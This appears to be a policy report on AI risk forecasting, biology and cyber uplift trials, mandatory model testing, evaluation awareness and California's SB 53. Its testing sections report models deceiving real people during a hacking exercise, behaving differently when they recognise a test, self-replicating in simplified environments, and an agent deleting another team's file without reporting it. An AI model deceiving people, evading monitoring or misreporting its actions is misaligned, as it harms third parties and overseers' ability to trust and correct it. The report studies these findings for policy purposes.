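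However, an event that kills 50 people is far from a catastrophe. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid, where a catastrophe kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If those were the only two possibilities, an expert who held these views and gave rapid progress a 25% chance would have an overall forecast of 4%. Learning which path AI had taken would then be worth about 8% of the maximum. No question for 2030 in the adversarial collaboration was worth that much to the median member of either group. Evidence about the pace of progress may therefore matter more to this broader panel than the 2023 study suggested.

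The institute's summary gives these catastrophe figures for experts only, so it does not show whether superforecasters have moved closer to them. The experts on the panel are also a different group from the eleven concerned participants of 2023, and they judged a less extreme outcome. The gap has narrowed on how much AI will change society, and little gap remains on near-term harm, but there is still no evidence that the gap has closed on catastrophe, where the dispute began.

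## A laboratory trial of AI help for novices, and how it moved forecasts

The laboratory trial that let researchers compare forecasts before and after a result concerned the danger that AI might help someone cause an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. Such an epidemic would be a far smaller disaster than the extinction or collapse considered in the adversarial collaboration.

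Respondents also considered thirteen capabilities that AI models might gain. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark (a standard set of questions) on troubleshooting virology experiments. The median expert thought the yearly risk would rise fivefold, to 1.5%, if models could do this by early 2026. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

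Most respondents expected models to reach that standard after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, a few months after they answered.

The survey also covered protective measures. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept their frontier models private and hardened them against attempts to bypass their refusals, and if the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These measures would remove almost nine-tenths of the increase, so someone could favour them while unsure how much AI helps.

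The survey answers implied that the median expert's forecast would rise towards 1.5% once o3 had passed the test. But when the institute surveyed 77 forecasters later in 2025, the median was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader definition of an outbreak in the same year. The comparison is rough, because the samples differed and AI companies had been adding safeguards, but it suggests either that people overestimate how much a test result will change their forecasts or that they take a test less seriously once a model has passed it.

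### The trial

A high score on a virology benchmark shows that a model can answer difficult questions, but not that an untrained person can use the answers at a laboratory bench. Uplift trials test this by comparing people with and without AI help. Most early trials were too small to support firm conclusions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) lists two laboratory studies from 2025 that had eight and ten participants.

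Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a much larger trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without guidance on tasks that stand in for parts of the process of making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

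The preregistered main measure was success on all three core tasks. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) succeeded, which was not a statistically significant difference (*P* = 0.759). The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks and intermediate steps. Because so few people had completed all three tasks, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is therefore evidence against a large effect in mid-2025, but it does not rule out a moderate benefit or a slight hindrance.

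No law required the collection of these data. The trial was funded by two philanthropic funders and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models. Hong and colleagues say that funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Advance registration and blind assessment also made it harder for anyone to bias the result.

### What forecasters expected

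The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the trial's results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Median forecast of success on all three core tasks | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
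| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, perhaps because virologists have forgotten how hard their routine work is for beginners. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and even the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate.

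The same people also forecast the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range comparable to the ratio between the concerned and sceptical medians in the adversarial collaboration.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers narrowed substantially. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial result most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

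The forecast risk fell by only a third, even though the result surprised most of the people who saw it. One reason is that an outbreak requires much more than laboratory skill. Another is that the forecasts included accidents and attacks unrelated to AI, and even a perfectly reassuring trial of AI could not remove that part of the risk. Opinion shifted more on the narrower question of whether novices could complete the whole process of producing a virus.

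In an account published by METR (2026), one of the trial's leaders thinks the internet group's result was valuable in its own right. Experts had disagreed about how much novices could do unaided, and without this result as a baseline they would have struggled to interpret any later finding about AI.

A worrying result might have moved forecasts more. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat with newer models in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and 5% of the internet group did. The median outbreak forecast rose to 0.7%, and to 1.3% with a 50% success rate. But forecasters who had seen the 2025 result considered such outcomes unlikely. They expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030, which limits the value of information they could expect from a repeat.

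### Learning from the trial or from each other

The narrower range is the finding most relevant to whether evidence can reduce disagreement, but the survey cannot show what caused the narrowing. Before answering again, forecasters saw both the trial result and one another's forecasts. Someone who had said 5% and then learned that the typical answer was 0.3% might have lowered their forecast without learning anything about biology. Twelve people also dropped out between the surveys, and if their views were extreme, the range would have shrunk without anyone changing their mind. Other news during those three months could also have contributed.

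Nearly three times as many people lowered their forecasts as raised them, which suggests they were responding to a reassuring result, not only moving towards the middle of the group. If they had only been moving towards the middle, those who started below it should have raised their forecasts about as often as those above it lowered theirs. This is weak evidence, since people with very low forecasts may not have bothered to adjust them.

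A better design would randomly assign forecasters to see the trial result, the other forecasts, both, or neither. With 77 people, each of the four groups would have only about 19 members, probably too few to detect a change as small as this one. Recruiting more forecasters would cost little compared with the trial.

### Why the result did not settle the question

Very few people completed all three core tasks, and Active Site acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

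The result also seems to conflict with evidence from computer-based tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Answers from novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those from novices with only the internet. On three of the four benchmarks with an expert comparison, novices with AI did better than the experts. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices were not getting the models' best answers.

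The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* supports the same conclusion. It found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology experiment as people using the internet alone. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* also quotes the institute as saying that, in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This is consistent with Active Site's result, since four novices with AI succeeded there too, but judging AI's effect requires knowing how many would have succeeded without it.

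One explanation for the gap is that benchmarks test written knowledge, whereas laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing or watching. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Another explanation is that the models were not good enough yet. Better models would remove the second obstacle but perhaps not the first, so the two explanations imply different forecasts. People who favoured either explanation could therefore take the same result as support, as Anna and Ben did with their alarm rate.

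*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, tries to separate the explanations. Rodriguez and colleagues read participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. For one core task, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as passing a planning step that needed only a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. Wrong advice from the models may therefore account for some of the failures that had looked like a lack of practical skill.

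The 29 may also have been the more capable participants, so 41% could overstate how well the others would have done with better advice. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025, and they expect that later trials could find greater uplift. If they are right, the forecasters' 7% for a 2026 repeat is too low. Active Site says it intends to run a repeat, which would test this.

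Developers still report benchmark scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places a model called Beam among the best performers on the virology test's text questions, on which experts score 21.1%. A low score used to provide some reassurance, but leading models now beat the experts, so the test can't rule out danger. The trial has also made it less clear how much alarm a high score justifies.

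### Later trials and decisions

An uplift trial published in May 2026, which RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute, tested AI help with cyberattacks instead. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report that 157 people attempted hacking exercises, half of them with AI. AI generally did not make people significantly more likely, in the statistical sense, to complete a whole attack, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Half of the AI users encountered refusals, which Active Site had tried to avoid in its own trial by switching off the filters.

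Both trials found signs that AI helped with early steps, but no clear effect on completing the whole task. Neither shows what a more skilled person could do with AI. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

METR credits Active Site's trial with lowering several people's estimates of current risk, but does not mention any law or product release that changed because of it. Smaller trials have had a more visible effect on company decisions. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter protections to the model. The tests informed a decision that Anthropic already had to make under rules it had written beforehand.

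### How long the evidence took

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The last session was in August 2025, forecasters gave their second answers in November at the earliest, and the paper appeared in February 2026. It probably took 12 to 18 months to get from the start of design to updated forecasts, depending on whether the team's year includes the analysis. During the eight weeks of laboratory work alone, companies launched four new frontier models.

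The hacking trial took nearly nine months from its first session in September 2025 to publication, not counting the time spent on design. By then one of the models it tested, o3, was more than a year old.

Repeating an existing design should be faster. METR proposes large trials about every six months to show how far people can trust the benchmark scores that companies collect for new models in between. It considers a shortage of people who can run such trials a bigger obstacle than money. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds a problem after release, but a company can't do this for models that anyone can download. METR also advises companies to develop those safeguards, and consider which results would require them, before the results arrive.

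So far these trials have depended on willing funders, researchers and governments. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report how much uplift their models could provide.

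## Required testing of AI models

A duty to report uplift would be one kind of required testing. Any law that requires testing has to specify who chooses the tests, who runs them, what access the testers get, who sees the results, and what happens after a bad result. These choices largely determine whose mind the results could change. A concerned forecaster has little reason to be reassured by a good score on tests that the developer chose and graded itself. If only the developer and a ministry see the results, nobody else can learn from them.

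### Four testing arrangements

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, attack them to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce the risks. By default, this class includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The duties began on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

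A code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, and Meta declined. Signatories choose their own tests, but must cover hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before release they send a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The Commission can run its own evaluation, demand access to the model, and ultimately order a company to withdraw it.

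In Britain, testing depends on the companies' consent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) chooses and runs its own tests before and after release, and developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. This seems to have had some effect. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* found that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. But Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 after giving access only to US vetting organisations, the first time it had bypassed AISI. AISI did test the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its release.

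The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, also relies on voluntary agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic first signed with its predecessor in 2024. It can test openly published models without permission. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were twelve times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the government would count as a bad result.

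The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, comes closest to a pure evidence-seeking policy. The Department of Energy would test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. On request, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who released a covered model without taking part would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day, but models would not have to pass the tests. The results would inform a plan for permanent federal oversight, due within 360 days and updated yearly. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

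The bill has some weaknesses as a source of evidence. The department would offer classified testing, so most of the people who disagree about the risk might never see the results. The bill also counts any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction" as a loss-of-control scenario, which covers ordinary errors as well as rogue behaviour. Congress would learn little about catastrophe from a count of such incidents. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill also provides no new money.

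That review predicts that the testing programme would turn into active regulation. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that works on extreme AI risks, partly agrees and welcomes the bill as an institutional foundation for governing AI. A sceptic who opposes the bill may therefore be objecting to what would come after the tests. The bill was still in committee as of June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it.

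| | EU AI Act and code | UK AISI | US CAISI | Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | Developer, within set risk areas | AISI | CAISI | Department of Energy |
| Who runs them | Developer and outside evaluators; the Commission can run its own | AISI | CAISI | Department of Energy, with outside assessors where feasible |
| Access | Commission can demand it | By agreement | By agreement, or through open release | Code, data and weights on request |
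| Who sees the results | AI Office; the public may get a summary | Developer and government; some publication | Developer and government; some publication | Developer and Congress; testing is classified |
| After a bad result | Developer must reduce the risk; the Commission can order withdrawal | No automatic legal consequence | No automatic legal consequence | No automatic legal consequence |
| Status in late 2026 | Enforceable since August | Voluntary | Voluntary | Not enacted |

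### What testers have found

The question that did most to narrow disagreement in the 2023 adversarial collaboration was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Testers have since reported some of these abilities. The UK AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems, and the success rate on its self-replication tasks in simplified environments rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. METR's recent pre-release reviews have focused instead on whether models can automate AI research. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research.

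AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes. The model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

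People concerned about AI risk can point out that the model deceived people outside the test to reach a goal. Sceptics can reply that the testers had asked for hacking, removed the safeguards and left the internet connected. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations closest to the evidence both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested.

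Official decisions changed within weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests in August and resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Jones also reports that the US government banned exports of an earlier generation of Mythos over the summer, after the Department of Commerce warned that users might bypass its safeguards. The government later restored access.

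It is not known whether sceptics changed their forecasts. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's survey of May and June 2026 was too early to capture any reaction. The findings are also weaker than the one that participants in the adversarial collaboration considered, since nobody has reported a model that can do all three things outside a simplified environment. In November 2026, after the incidents, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expected human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects. The clearest recorded change was by a developer that already took the risk seriously.

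### Why a clean result proves less

One verified run is enough to show that a model can do something. After AISI's nine runs, nobody can reasonably claim that Mythos 5 never acts outside its instructions against real people. Had all 43 runs been clean, they would not have proved that it never does, because a model that misbehaves in 7% of runs has about a one in twenty chance of completing 43 runs without misbehaving.

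If *n* independent runs produce no incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be 1%, and a model that carries out a million similar tasks a day could then misbehave 10,000 times a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

Even that calculation assumes that the test resembles ordinary use and that the testers notice every incident. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some. Testers may also miss abilities that appear later, when users find better prompts, connect the model to new tools or train it further. For these reasons, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the science of testing as too young for a test to certify that a system is safe.

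A test that finds a dangerous capability does less to resolve the larger dispute about AI risk than it seems to, because it settles only a narrow question. A model may be able to copy itself in a simplified environment, but this does not establish that it would do so in use, that people would fail to stop it, or that a catastrophe would follow. Sceptics can accept the test result and still doubt each of these later steps. Tests that find no dangerous capability reassure people who are concerned about AI risk only after such results have accumulated over years.

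### Models that recognise the test

Clean results are even less informative if models behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the same figure.

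A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure that Anthropic publishes, of how often awareness of a test influences a real choice. Investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scores whether there was such an influence. The judge found one in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the influence made behaviour better or worse, or by how much, so readers cannot correct for it.

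Asking a model whether it knows it is being tested is not a reliable check. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. There is also some direct evidence that this awareness changes behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and inserting awareness reduced it.

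The earlier safeguard example shows how much less useful a test could be if models recognise it. That test caught 80% of real dangers and gave a false alarm 10% of the time, and the safeguard was worth buying if the chance of danger was above 10%. Suppose dangerous models recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever they do. The test then catches only 40% of dangers. For someone who starts at 20%, an all-clear now lowers the estimate only to 14%, instead of 5%. This person would buy the safeguard after either result, so the test is worth nothing to them. Someone who starts at 5% would still act on an alarm, but the test's value to them falls from 2.65 units to 0.85. If dangerous models recognised the test seven times out of eight, they would set off alarms no more often than safe ones, so neither result would be informative.

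Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is a problem first for people who are concerned about AI risk, because they need believable evidence of safety before they can relax. Sceptics mainly need believable evidence of danger, and dangerous behaviour is, if anything, more convincing when the model knew that people might be watching.

### Comparable tests, deeper access and repeated testing

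One reply is to improve the tests. Testers can make them look more like ordinary work and keep the questions secret so that developers do not train on them. They can also put every developer's models through the same test. The AI security company Gray Swan does this with 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. Gray Swan keeps the test items private and publishes every result, so a developer cannot choose which scores the public sees.

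The tracker's test of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task, covers 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

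Comparing models shows how much cheating varies, which a test of one model cannot. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested on cyber tasks cheated, but that finding alone doesn't show how much the models differ. The nearly eightyfold range in the results above suggests that cheating depends heavily on the model and how the developer trained it. Rates also vary widely within one company, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. A regulator could ask the worst performers to match the best without taking any position on catastrophic risk.

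If some models recognise the scenarios more often than others, that may explain part of the difference in their scores. Cheating on office tasks is also only indirect evidence about the risk of a disaster.

Another response is to give testers deeper access. Apollo Research (2026) regards evaluation awareness as a threat in its own right, because a model that can deceive may appear harmless in tests and behave differently in use. A tester who can read a model's reasoning, inspect its internal activity and talk to the people who trained it depends less on how the model behaves in the test. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 with its reasoning visible, along with 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like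 access.

METR has shown that it will disagree with a company that gives it access. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. But the company under review has usually controlled what outsiders may publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a later report. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review, though it removed nothing.

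Redaction mattered more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Sceptics who distrust METR's judgement therefore learn little from the report. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A law could take away the developer's power to redact and let a government see everything, but much of the evidence would still be ambiguous.

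Testers can also repeat their tests after release. AISI recommends this whenever a model gains new tools or further training, or when outsiders discover a new way to draw out its abilities. It proposes starting with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including checks and reporting. Testers would move on to expert attacks and uplift trials only if the early results were worrying, because these can take several weeks or more. Repeat tests help testers assess abilities that users discover late and compare a model's behaviour in tests with its record in use.

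### Agreeing on the trigger

Governments and companies can also use if-then commitments to decide in advance how they will respond to a test result. Transformer gives an example from Holden Karnofsky, who has helped develop the idea. If a model could stand in for an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons, its developer could release it only with safeguards that would reliably stop a determined person, and would have to store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them.

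The two sides would expect such a promise to cost different amounts. Suppose the protection would cost 100 units. The median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration gave the METR finding a 1% chance, and so would expect a promise tied to that finding to cost one unit. Yael, the concerned participant in the median pair on that question, gave it 31.5% and so would expect a cost of 31.5 units, but also thinks the protection would be needed. The two sides can still disagree about the probability of catastrophe, as long as they agree that the finding, if it came, would justify the protection.

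That agreement depends on trusting the test. A sceptic who expects frequent false alarms will consider the commitment burdensome, and someone worried about AI risk who expects models to hide their abilities will doubt that it offers protection. A useful commitment therefore also has to state what happens when the test is inconclusive.

Anthropic sets the risk thresholds for its own models and judges whether a model has crossed them. Its system card places Mythos 5.1 above a threshold called CB-1, which means the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It places the model below CB-2, the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic held this judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous generally available model. Anthropic's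 *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the thresholds for new biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. Such changes may correct mistakes, but they also let the company revise its own commitments. A rule allowing changes only before a model's tests begin would permit corrections while preventing anyone from changing a threshold after seeing the results.

The three main views on enforcement are that the commitments should remain voluntary, that governments should write them, and that the law should make companies write and follow their own. Transformer favours the third, which was the approach of SB 1047, because competition tempts companies to break voluntary promises and nobody yet knows enough to set the thresholds in law. The EU's code takes a similar approach. Signatories must define in advance which levels of risk they would accept, and may go ahead with a model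 only if it stays within them.

### What happened when chemical laws required data

Chemical regulation is an older case in which lawmakers had to decide how to handle untested products. The dispute was over which of tens of thousands of industrial chemicals harmed people or the environment. The US and the EU took opposite positions on who should act first.

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to make manufacturers test a chemical. The agency first had to show that existing data were inadequate, and that the chemical either might present an unreasonable risk or was made in large quantities with substantial exposure. It then had to write a formal rule that could survive a challenge in court. The agency often needed test data to justify requiring a test. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes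 for Congress, found that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews in 1979.

Companies had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but did not have to test it first, and only about 15% of the notices included health or safety test data. Data were also scarce for common chemicals. In 1998 the EPA looked at nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. It found a full set of basic toxicity data for only 7% of them and none for 43%. That year it asked companies to fill the gaps voluntarily, and they agreed to provide data on more than 2,000 chemicals. The voluntary programme covered far more chemicals than two decades of compulsory testing had, but no company agreed to provide data on some of them, and the EPA could not easily compel any to do so.

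The EU shifted the burden of proof to companies with its chemicals regulation, REACH, which took effect in June 2007 under the slogan "no data, no market". Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, and larger quantities require more tests. Companies selling the same substance submit data jointly. REACH set registration deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018, starting with the largest quantities and some of the most hazardous substances. By the last deadline, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances.

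Many registration files had gaps, or relied on data from similar chemicals without good justification. In 2020 the EU raised the minimum share of files that its chemicals agency must check, from 5% to 20%. But the files did give regulators a starting point. By 2025 the agency had listed about 250 entries as substances of very high concern, based partly on registration data. Listing can lead to a requirement for special permission to use a substance.

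Congress amended the US law in June 2016. The EPA can now order tests directly when it needs data to assess a chemical, without first showing a risk. It must also decide whether each new chemical is safe before it goes on sale. The agency did not issue its first test orders for existing chemicals under the new power until January 2021. In 2024 it banned the last type of asbestos still imported into the US, 33 years after a court had overturned most of its earlier ban.

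The voluntary arrangements in Britain and the US resemble the EPA's 1998 request because they produce a good deal of evidence but depend on who agrees to take part. Unlike the 1976 law, the Risk Evaluation Act would not require the government to find a danger first, because training compute would trigger the duty to take part. The EU's AI rules are closer to REACH because they require a report before a model goes on the market.

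Chemicals were easier to test than AI models in one respect. A chemical has the same properties in a laboratory as in a factory and may stay on sale for decades, so data that took eleven years to collect were still useful. An AI model may behave differently under test than in use, and a newer model may replace it within months.

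## Incident reporting under California's frontier AI law

Incident reports can supply evidence that tests cannot, because they record model behavior that nobody expected. California became the first US state to require developers of frontier models to report incidents when Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026.

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. SB 53, now California's frontier AI law, was then a smaller bill about public computing and whistleblowers. Three weeks after the report appeared, Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, expanded SB 53 to put much of the report's advice into law. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, cites the report's principle of "trust but verify". Under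 this principle, companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, decide how to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and the government checks their claims.

The final law relies more on trust than on verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. An earlier version of the law, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, set the revenue threshold for large developers at $100 million and required them to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency. Legislators later raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped the shutdown disclosure.

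### What developers must report

The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. According to AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the heavier duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

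The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported in October that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the compute threshold. DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, despite performing poorly in US government security tests. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

Covered developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

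- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to draw out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

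Under the law, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. This threshold is much lower than the ones in the forecasting studies. A frontier model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

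Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. They could be valuable because companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. However, officials receive only a summary of the developer's own assessment and must restrict it to staff who need to know.

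Whistleblowers are a check on both kinds of report. Wiener's July 2025 version of the bill protected employees and contractors, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The law's special protection applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues able to deal with the problem, but not reports to the press. Other employees keep California's general protection for people who report lawbreaking, which may not help an engineer who sees something alarming but legal.

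Under the whistleblower provisions, a protected employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" before it has hurt anyone. Officials could therefore learn of events too minor for the incident rules, if an employee is willing to risk their career by reporting them.

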